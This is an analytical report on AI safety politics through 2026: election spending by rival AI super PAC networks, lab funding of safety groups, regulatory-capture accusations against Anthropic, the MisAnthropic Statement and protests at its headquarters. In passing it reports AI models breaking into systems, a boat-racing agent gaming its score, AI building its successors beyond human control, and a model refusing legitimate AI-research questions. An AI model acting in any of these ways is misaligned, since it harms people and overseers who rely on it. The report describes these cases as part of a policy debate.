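The result doesn't show that the money had no effect, because there is no second election to compare it with. Lasher was already expected to win, and he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Bores might have done worse without the $19 million, and he might have won if $8 million hadn't been spent against him.

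Money can also affect politicians who weren't on the ballot. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly sending these politicians a signal. Leading the Future was warning legislators not to write AI laws without the industry, while Public First Action was promising to support those who did. A legislator who watched the Bores race would have learned that both groups would follow through.

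The attack also hurt Leading the Future. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, a period that began just before Bores lost. Brockman later dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. He told colleagues that the group "keeps reflecting on the company", in a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. If the Bores race was the main reason he dropped those plans, Leading the Future lost far more in donations than the $8 million it spent on the race.

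The race is also a warning for safety groups. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He described the fight as one between companies even though Anthropic had forbidden Public First Action to spend Anthropic's gift on such a race. Public First Action had the disadvantage of being linked to a lab but couldn't use the lab's money to help Bores.

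### The November results

| Network | Reported spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 (85%), with two races not yet called |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's spending figure is its own count and probably includes more than direct support for candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by the Intercept that found that the two networks together spent only $50.7 million in the primaries. They largely withdrew after that, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

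Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't mean it had more influence. Suppose that, without a network's help, 40 of the candidates it backs would each have a 95% chance of winning and another eight would each have a 25% chance. Even if its money has no effect, the network can expect 38 of the first group and two of the second to win, which is 40 victories out of 48, or 83%.

Leading the Future made similar choices in practice. It gave most of its support to candidates already expected to win, and most of those it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED. It spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

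Public First's 59% is just as hard to interpret. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the Democrats won decisively across the country and that several Republicans backed by one of Public First's super PACs lost. A group that supports both parties will lose races in such a year even if voters like its position on AI. Public First's winners may also have had other advantages. Prediction markets had favoured Rutinel to win his primary since December, six months before Latino Victory Fund's advertisements for him appeared.

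The money is more likely to have mattered in close primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't choose by party. Public First spent about $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. One narrow win is weak evidence, and comparing many similar primaries, some with AI money and some without, would provide better evidence.

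A win rate also doesn't measure what the winners do in office. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, who both wrote state AI bills, will enter the House with Public First's help. They could help a safety campaign more than a larger number of grateful members with no interest in the subject. Their votes and bills over the next two years will be much better evidence of this than their election.

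Even if the two sides spent equally, they would not have equal power, because an industry group can often succeed by getting one chamber of Congress to delay or dilute a bill, while a safety group needs a majority in both chambers and a president who will sign. But two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now fear those voters more than the industry's money.

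Safety groups have another way to pay for elections. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a $5 million tech-worker and union super PAC that opposes the industry's spending. Democratic organisers founded it, according to Axios. The group spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. As in other races, the money may not have decided the result. But the group could spend all its money on elections, and opponents would find it harder to portray it as one lab's agent.

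### Grants and silence

Most safety groups don't run election advertisements, but they need money for salaries and offices, so the same problem arises with grants. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, every 1% of the company that the founders own is worth $15 billion, of which they have pledged $12 billion.

CAIS, which published the MisAnthropic Statement, claims that Anthropic's leaders are nearly the only funders of AI safety work. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, says some groups backed a critical statement in private but were afraid to sign it. If both claims are right, the organisations best able to judge Anthropic may be reluctant to criticise it in public.

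The first claim is too strong as a description of past funding:

- Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has long been one of the field's main donors. He and his wife fund Good Ventures, a foundation with $10.1 billion in assets at its latest available filing, and work with the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to these groups, compiled the figures.
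- METR, which tests what frontier models can do, announced $71 million in new commitments over six months and says it accepts no money from labs, though labs give it free use of their models.
- Donors other than Anthropic provided about three-quarters of the money Public First Action said it had raised by the end of June.

None of these donors runs Anthropic, but some have a financial connection to it. Tallinn led its first big investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes later estimated that the holding Moskovitz donated was at most 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $12 billion at the listing's valuation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says the shares didn't go to his organisation,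 but the organisation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei.

Protos was reporting an allegation by the writer Kevin Bass that this money compromises METR's evaluations, and had not verified it. Donations that pass from a shareholder to a foundation to an evaluator give outsiders a reason to ask questions, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a finding. CAIS could more easily defend the claim that much of the field's funding comes from people who have invested in Anthropic.

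Its claim may also become more accurate. METR's new commitments amount to $142 million a year, so $12 billion could fund them at that level for more than 80 years. If the founders own even a few per cent of Anthropic and give a large part of their pledge to AI safety, they could easily provide more than all the field's earlier donors combined. Employees' donations, some of which the company will match three to one, would add to this.

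Hendrycks's claim is harder to test because he has not named the groups. Some organisations with funding from Anthropic's early investors do criticise the company. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was among the strongest critics of Anthropic's leaked federal bill. But Encode's known grant came through Tallinn's fund, and Tallinn may be happy for Encode to attack Anthropic. A group hoping for a grant from Anthropic's founders, by contrast, could keep quiet for years before receiving any money, so a list of past grants can't prove Hendrycks wrong.

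A group may also decline to sign because it opposes singling out one lab or needs Anthropic's help with a bill. Hendrycks has an interest in attributing missing signatures to fear, since that looks better for his campaign than disagreement would. He could strengthen the claim without exposing anyone by letting an independent journalist read the messages and publish how many groups mentioned funding.

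Public First Action is a more direct test of whether a lab's money keeps a group quiet. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it listed the group's priorities, which included opposing preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Anthropic's leaked October draft offered preemption in exchange for weaker safeguards. If Public First Action was independent of Anthropic, its largest known donor, it should have been willing to oppose that draft as openly as if it had come from OpenAI.

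### Rules for accepting the money

Refusing all lab money is the simplest rule, and evaluators and watchdogs should follow it, because their work is worth little if people doubt their independence. For other groups, refusal may mean having far less to spend than the industry does. A group that accepts should adopt rules before the first gift arrives:

- Publish each large donor's name, the amount and any restrictions when the gift arrives, and always before an election it might affect. Small donors can stay private, since OpenAI's subpoenas gave them a good reason to want that.
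- Cap the share that comes from any one lab, counting gifts from its executives and staff. With a 25% cap, Public First Action would have needed at least $160 million in total before it could accept all of Anthropic's $40 million.
- Report money from foundations that hold a lab's shares separately. It needn't count towards the cap, but readers should be able to see it.
- Don't let a donor see or approve statements, grades or endorsements before publication. The written gift agreement should say that the group may oppose the donor's bills and criticise its conduct.
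- Ask for the whole gift at the start, or for fixed payments over several years that the donor can't cancel because of something the group says. Keep enough unrestricted money to survive without a renewal.
- Have someone with no ties to the donor compare, once a year, how the group treated that lab and its rivals over similar acts, and publish the comparison.

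## Answering the charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of AI safety laws were accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture four months before its first gift to Public First Action. The accusation also hurts campaigners who have never taken a lab's money, because it makes their bills look like one company's plan to hold back its competitors. To answer it, a campaign has to know which parts are true.

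### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who look closely at AI, he said, find "a real and mysterious creature" (Clark, 2025).

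He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems can pursue goals their makers never intended. In a 2016 OpenAI test, a program steering a boat in a racing game never finished the race but kept circling, crashing and catching fire, because hitting the same target repeatedly scored more points. He was also afraid because AI systems had begun to write some of the code used to build their successors.

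His policy request was mild by comparison. He wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he also said that some crisis would surely come and would give policymakers cover for more ambitious measures. He probably expected an accident and wanted disclosure rules in place before it happened, though a suspicious reader could take his remarks as a plan to frighten people into regulation.

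David Sacks made his accusation the next day. Besides accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, he called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress hadn't acted.

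The investor Reid Hoffman soon joined the dispute, calling Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosing that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sacks responded by accusing Hoffman of funding dirty tricks against President Trump, and that Elon Musk sided with Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, extended the attack to an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using California to make law for the whole country.

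Dario Amodei replied on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because tens of thousands of them were its customers. Much of the statement listed areas where Anthropic and the Trump administration agreed.

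### Testing the charge

Sacks made four claims at once: that Anthropic caused the wave of state bills, that the rules burden start-ups, that the company exaggerates the risks, and that it profits from the rules.

There is little evidence that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the state bills. Advocacy groups sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic declined to support SB 1047 as written, and endorsed SB 53 only after lawmakers had weakened it. Anton Leicht suspects in *Anthropic Against Itself* that SB 53 would have passed without the company. Anthropic did oppose the federal moratorium that would have blocked state laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1, a margin that no single company's lobbying can explain.

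Anthropic has since made Sacks's claim easier to believe. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei said the company had played "a key role" in SB 53 and other state laws. He was defending Anthropic's safety record, so he had a reason to claim credit, just as the company had a reason to play down its influence a year earlier. It would be fair to call Anthropic an important supporter of these laws, but not their main cause.

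The claim about start-ups is a weak criticism of SB 53, because the law's main duties don't apply to companies below the revenue threshold. In his post, Sacks didn't name any start-up that a state law had harmed. But Amodei gave no estimate of what SB 53 costs the companies it covers.

But even with an exemption, the burden falls unevenly on the companies that remain. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million a year, an invented figure. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay about 1% of it. Anthropic would pay less than 0.01%, since its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The burden would be heaviest for a young company just becoming big enough to compete.

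Start-ups could also lose out if new rules restricted open-weight models, which they can download and build on without paying a lab. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, Axios reported. Amodei said Anthropic had never called for banning them and described the less capable ones as "a public good". The company sells access to closed models, so lawmakers should examine anything it proposes about open ones especially carefully. But the state laws that Sacks complained about don't ban open models.

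It is harder to say whether Anthropic exaggerates. Freedom Bunker reports that Sacks, on his podcast in May 2025, accepted that superintelligence and widespread job losses were legitimate worries but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of hype. He and Anthropic therefore disagreed about how likely and how near the dangers were. The 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models supported Anthropic's view on hacking, but nothing comparable has settled the argument about extinction. Albergotti, who has long experience of judging corporate claims, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", though they could be sincere and still exaggerate.

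Anthropic has sometimes played down the danger of its own products. After its models' break-ins, it told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a badly configured test, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. It also disputed the seriousness of a security flaw that the White House had found, before export controls took two of its models offline. A company trying to create as much fear as possible would have made both episodes sound more alarming. Giving strong warnings about AI in general and milder ones about Claude looks more like ordinary self-interest.

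Anthropic does gain something from the rules, which make its rivals pay for work it already does. But its politics have also lost it a Pentagon contract and made the White House hostile to it. In April 2026, Sacks allowed that the company's motives might be ideological but still called its approach regulatory capture because it "creates moats" that new companies can't cross, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). This accusation is more useful than the original one because a campaign can check a bill's effects without knowing Amodei's motives.

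### Bootleggers and Baptists

Economists have a model for laws that attract both idealists and profiteers. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, described it in his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they make more money when their legal competitors are closed. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

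The bootleggers can profit from Sunday closing whether or not it is a good law. Its merit depends on how much harm drinking does, how much less people drink when the bars close, and how much the law burdens everyone else. Similarly, a rule that makes every large lab test its models could help Anthropic against xAI and still protect the public. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the general point that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

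Yandle warned, though, that a carefully written regulation can restrict competition while people believe it serves only the public interest. One of his examples is a provision in Magna Carta that required all cloth to have the dimensions used by London's weavers. Buyers may have liked a standard width, but weavers elsewhere had to change their methods while the Londoners carried on as before. A law copied from one lab's safety framework could have a similar effect.

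The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The advocates can accept the comparison and use it to check a bill for clauses that help the lab without doing much for safety.

| Provision | How Anthropic could gain | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework | Rivals have to do work it already does | A way to check every large developer |
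| SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold | Little, since it frees smaller competitors from the main duties | Lower costs for small firms, but fewer checks on their models |
| Independent evaluations in the Massachusetts bill | A smaller adjustment than its rivals face | Outside judgements of all large labs' models, including Claude |
| Limits on state courts in Anthropic's leaked draft, as Calvin reads them | A state would find it harder to suspend its models | Protection against abusive orders, but less protection in an emergency |

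The last row looks most like capture, but it would weaken regulation, the opposite of what Sacks alleged. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. Campaigners who dismiss every accusation of capture as industry propaganda could easily miss that kind of capture.

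Researchers disagree about how often the kind of regulatory capture Sacks described occurs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, though it warns that special interests would sway a central AI regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies control the resources, and regulators depend on those companies for expertise.

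Tran and colleagues tested one route to regulatory capture, the evidence that companies submit when federal agencies ask for comments. In 2,664 comments on 40 AI proposals and requests for information, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did in comments of the same length. Businesses don't seem to be overwhelming regulators with research, at least in public. Anthropic's draft bill reached lawmakers in private, and a study of public comments can't detect that.

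### From the "DMV for AI" to the stock market listing

Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after Amodei defended Anthropic's record on regulation in a post on X. Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that a federal AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that the approval process would delay models while China moved ahead.

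Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He admitted that big chains probably comply more easily, but said the public is still better off with the rules. Sacks's image also fits poorly with his accusation of capture. If only the most powerful models have to queue, Anthropic will spend more time waiting than a start-up that doesn't make them. It would be odd for Anthropic to want a slow regulator in order to hurt small competitors, though such a regulator might still be a bad idea.

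In September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Sacks told him and Sam Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he argued, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the post.

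Part of this challenge is fair, since Anthropic can delay its own models whenever it likes. But Sacks told the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence while accusing them of wanting to form a cartel. An agreement between the two leading firms to hold back a product would worry antitrust lawyers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which supports Sacks, acknowledges that such talks could break antitrust law unless the government is involved.

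By then critics were also making the charge against the people who would check the labs. Sacks said METR, the evaluator that Amodei had suggested, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeated the point in October and added that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has a far more direct reason to please Anthropic than METR does, since METR says it takes no money from labs.

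The listing in November prompted more accusations of regulatory capture. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for The Blaze, called it the culmination of a campaign to rig the industry's rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) described the AI safety industry as "a creature of Amodei and his associates". Sacks responded to Amodei's second essay on pacing by asking whether he knew what his own lobbyists were pushing for. If Sacks meant the leaked draft, that was a good question, because the draft was more lenient than what Amodei had called for in public. But that leniency doesn't support Sacks's older complaint about rules that only a giant company could survive.

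### What changed for advocates

The clearest effect on advocates is that critics now examine their funding and contacts. Townhall reported that the first three accounts to promote Jacob Coxon's resignation post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also said that Coxon had received a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Wilcox added that a public relations firm was arranging interviews for Coxon the next day. These details help opponents argue that the publicity was coordinated, but they don't make Coxon's warning false, and a person about to make worldwide news might well want professional help.

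There is much less evidence that the charge changed what groups did. Encode has kept its distance from Anthropic, and in October 2026 Calvin published a list of nine complaints about the company, including its spending on AI that speeds up AI research and its draft bill. But he was objecting to Anthropic's conduct, and he might have done so even if Sacks had never posted anything. Any caution in October 2025 would also be hard to attribute to the charge, because Calvin revealed that same month that a sheriff had come to his home with OpenAI's subpoena, as The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reported.

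The same problem affects claims about new messengers. Public First Action's founders came from both parties, which was sensible for a movement that its critics link with the left, but that doesn't show they were responding to Sacks. Anthropic's change of tone is easier to document. Amodei's statement agreed with Vice President JD Vance, praised Trump's AI plan and mentioned the Republicans on Anthropic's staff. Leicht noticed that a later Anthropic announcement about data centres also stressed the company's interest in building in America.

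Republican legislators didn't abandon Anthropic or safety bills after the charge. Seven weeks later, the company's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified by invitation before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Republican Pete Ricketts (Chhabra 2025, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*), even though he had worked in the Biden administration and critics had attacked Anthropic for hiring former Biden officials. In 2026 a Republican co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and Illinois passed its audit law almost unanimously.

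These examples suggest that the charge did limited damage in legislatures, but they don't measure that damage. The hearing was about China, not safety rules, and Republicans who backed a federal bill got preemption in return. The summer's hacking incidents probably changed more minds than anything Sacks or Anthropic said. Sacks's view still had the most influence in the White House, where he had worked.

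### Can one company play every part?

Leicht thinks Anthropic's critics were mostly wrong about its motives but had noticed a real problem. Besides building frontier models, the company was trying to be three things at once:

- a neutral authority, which uses its inside knowledge to tell the world what AI is doing;
- a policy advocate, which supports particular bills;
- a political renegade, which keeps its distance from the Trump administration while its competitors move closer.

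The first role matters most to him. When an AI system nearly causes a disaster, somebody has to recognise what happened and persuade others of it, and a frontier lab is well placed to do that. But if the lab also wants a law, sceptics will assume that it chose or exaggerated its evidence to get one. The lab may then publish something more alarming to overcome their doubts, which makes them even more suspicious. Leicht advised Anthropic to do less politics and protect its credibility.

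Several of his predictions came true in 2026. Anthropic funded Public First, and opponents used this against it, as he expected. He also warned that Anthropic's distance from the administration would hurt it, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company within months. By July, Axios described it as alone on "an island of its own principles", at odds with the rest of the industry or the government over open models, military use, regulation and its complaints about Chinese labs copying Claude. The dispute over the security flaw also supports his argument, because the White House acted on its own view of the danger rather than Anthropic's.

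But Anthropic was less isolated than this suggests. More than 1,100 employees across the industry backed the July statement on pacing, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September. Anthropic's rivals would probably not have responded this way if its warnings had lost all authority. Its politics did not prevent commercial success either, since it reached a valuation of $965 billion in May.

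Leicht may also have been too hopeful about neutrality. METR sells no models, yet Sacks attacked its independence. If Anthropic had stopped endorsing bills, its critics could still have pointed to its investors, former employees and profits. Leicht did expect any change in reputation to take years. Campaigns that need convincing evidence sooner should get it from several labs and from government testers, so that a bill doesn't depend on whether lawmakers believe Anthropic.

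### Choosing a reply

Campaigners can defend the lab, ignore the accusation, or show that their bill has support that doesn't depend on the lab.

Defending Anthropic is risky because a campaign can't control what the company does next. A group that vouched for its good faith in October 2025 would have had to explain the abandoned pledge in February, the break-ins in July and the leaked draft in October. Opponents can also easily turn the argument towards the defender. Hoffman disclosed his firm's investment, but his defence of the company still gave Sacks a rich Democratic donor to attack. A campaign can correct a factual error, such as the claim that SB 53 puts start-ups under the same rules as Anthropic, without praising the company.

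Campaigners can reasonably ignore the accusation when it concerns only Anthropic. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Campaigners had no way to know who was right, and no bill depended on it. But staying silent is a poor response when a legislator asks whether Anthropic wrote the bill, a suspicion critics have raised repeatedly for more than a year.

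Independent support is the best reply, although it takes the most work. The sponsors can publish the bill's drafting history and their own funding sources, and bring in supporters such as unions, who have no reason to do Anthropic a favour. They should also choose arguments to suit the people in power. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later study of Yandle's model, finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. A Republican lawmaker, for example, may care more about foreign spies stealing a model than about a lab's corporate mission.

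Campaigns should also address the parts of the charge that are true. Regulators could set oversight fees in proportion to revenue. At 0.01%, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $50,000 a year, while Anthropic would pay $6.5 million at its August 2026 revenue rate. A bill could also strengthen product liability, which Sacks prefers to an approval process and which Townhall says would cost Anthropic more than audits. Liability alone would come too late to prevent a catastrophe, but adding it to testing rules would make the bill much harder to describe as a moat.

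A campaign's most persuasive evidence that it is independent of Anthropic may be a clause the company tried to remove. SB 1047's sponsors could point to the bill's whistleblower protections, which Anthropic asked lawmakers to narrow but which stayed in the bill.

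## Campaigning against a safety-focused lab by name

A campaign that wants to show it isn't working for Anthropic can also criticise the company by name. Few did so until recently. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Fortune noted that critics had mostly attacked OpenAI and left Anthropic alone. In November, around the company's stock market listing, campaigners published a statement against it, held two protests at its headquarters in one day and began a hunger strike outside the building.

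The people behind these actions had different goals, so it would be unfair to judge a protest against a research practice by whether it stopped a share sale.

### The 2025 hunger strike and the march that followed

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters with a chalkboard that read "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" at once and repair the harm already done. Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI with an activist he met through PauseAI, which doesn't allow civil disobedience. In 2022 he had gone without food for two weeks outside a Florida mayor's offices to draw attention to climate change.

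Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. This made the protest look less like a grudge against one company. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but neither lab responded. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes.

In March 2026 Trazzi helped organise a march by a group called Stop the AI Race. Nearly 200 people gathered outside Anthropic and asked Dario Amodei to commit publicly to pausing development, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. They then walked to OpenAI and xAI and made similar demands, so the organisers weren't singling out Anthropic.

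### What the MisAnthropic Statement claims

CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before the listing. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first with recursive self-improvement while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also say the company uses its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that serve its interests.

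Good evidence supports the charge about RSI. Mint reported that Anthropic's prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a possible competitive advantage. Claude reportedly made more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But the prospectus also said that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would not be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest*. The company can therefore say that it is building a supervised version of what it warns about. The signatories would have to show that this supervision will fail as Claude does more of the work, which they can't do in a statement of a few sentences.

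The National quoted a stronger charge from Max Tegmark, who said Anthropic's leaders warn about RSI in public but boast about it to prospective investors "in private". If he meant the prospectus, which anyone could read, the company was inconsistent but not secretive.

"Quietly" is also only partly right. Anthropic dropped its promise about ASL-4 tests without listing the change in its log, but in February it announced and explained its decision to drop the promise to pause. Exame reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that even that decision was not a change of direction.

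CAIS says Anthropic resisted SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act, and privately favoured letting federal law override state law. CAIS argues that Anthropic supported SB 53 because the company backs rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans. This explanation fits SB 53 well, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill.

The statement's best-known sentence, that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", is easy to defend by an absolute standard, but by that standard it is equally true of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS defends singling out Anthropic by arguing that a company can't convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. His complaint is more about Anthropic's honesty than about the danger it poses, and a campaign that uses it should say so, or readers will conclude that the other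 labs are safer.

### Why people who disagree signed it

The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence built in a race would kill everyone, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, who want AI development to go faster. The novelist Joanne Harris and Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild also signed.

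Supporters of faster development had their own complaints about Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal described them in a July report, which Hindustan Times carried as *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*. Start-up founders objected to Anthropic launching products that competed with other software companies, including its partner Figma. Researchers disliked a powerful model that refused to answer questions about AI research, and many people in the industry resented the company's warnings about open-weight models.

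Someone with these complaints can agree that Anthropic lobbies for "self-serving regulation" because they think the rules it wants are too strict, while CAIS thinks they are too weak. Hendrycks acknowledges that the signatories disagree about almost everything except the conflict between Anthropic's talk of safety and its race for more powerful systems. Such a broad list of signatories attracts news coverage, but they could hardly have agreed on a law to demand. Exame pointed out that the statement didn't ask investors to do anything specific either.

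Some critics of the company did not sign. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the wording was too strong, and some groups were afraid to sign, according to Hendrycks.

### The company's answer and everyone's interests

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the statement. The closest it had come to a substantive reply was a month earlier, when Amodei answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei listed aggressive filtering of dangerous biology questions, support for export controls, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these measures came at substantial cost. They are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic's safety work is only marketing, but they don't show that it isn't racing towards recursive self-improvement.

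Several people behind the statement have relevant interests. Igor Babuschkin, a signatory, co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. xAI named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in July 2023. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models and would suffer if lawmakers restricted them. Rasenberger's association has been involved in disputes over training AI on books. CAIS's political arm sponsored SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic helped weaken.

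None of this makes the claims false, and anyone can check them by comparing the versions of the RSP. But xAI has a much worse safety record than Anthropic, so readers may well ask why people with ties to xAI chose to target Anthropic. The statement also doesn't list its drafters. CAIS could have answered most of these doubts by naming the drafters, listing each signatory's ties to AI companies, and publishing what it asks of xAI.

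On the other side, Amodei, his staff and some of the safety field's main donors have financial ties to Anthropic. Most people who understand frontier labs well are connected to at least one of them, so it is more realistic to expect people to disclose their interests than to have none.

### Two protests on one day

On 19 November two groups protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. One of them, Ban RSI, wants governments to prohibit AI systems that can build more capable AI systems. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* reports that one of its activists, Sydney von Arx, called for a global ban. About three dozen people from the two groups had arrived by 11 a.m. The crowd later grew to around a hundred, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026).

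Ban RSI used Anthropic as a setting for its campaign against recursive self-improvement (RSI). Coxon told reporters that "it literally doesn't matter whether they invest", because what mattered was stopping RSI. He wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other labs for a complete ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said autonomous AI development was something a comic-book villain would attempt. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, worried that public shareholders would push Anthropic harder to keep its lead.

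Africanews' *US* (2026) reported that protesters chanted "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", referring to artificial superintelligence. The chant implies that building superintelligence is acceptable if people stay in charge and nobody hurries. A supporter of an outright halt, such as Holly Elmore, would object to that.

Stop AI members sang outside the building two days before Anthropic's listing, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026). On the day of the listing, they blocked the entrance. Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026) reported that police arrested four of them at the request of the building's owner and gave them citations.

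Stop AI has used this tactic against OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In February 2025 its members sat down in front of OpenAI's doors and police arrested three people, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The protesters wanted OpenAI to close and the government to ban artificial general intelligence permanently. Stop AI's blockade of Anthropic was therefore part of its opposition to all labs developing this technology.

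### Whether Ban RSI was too friendly

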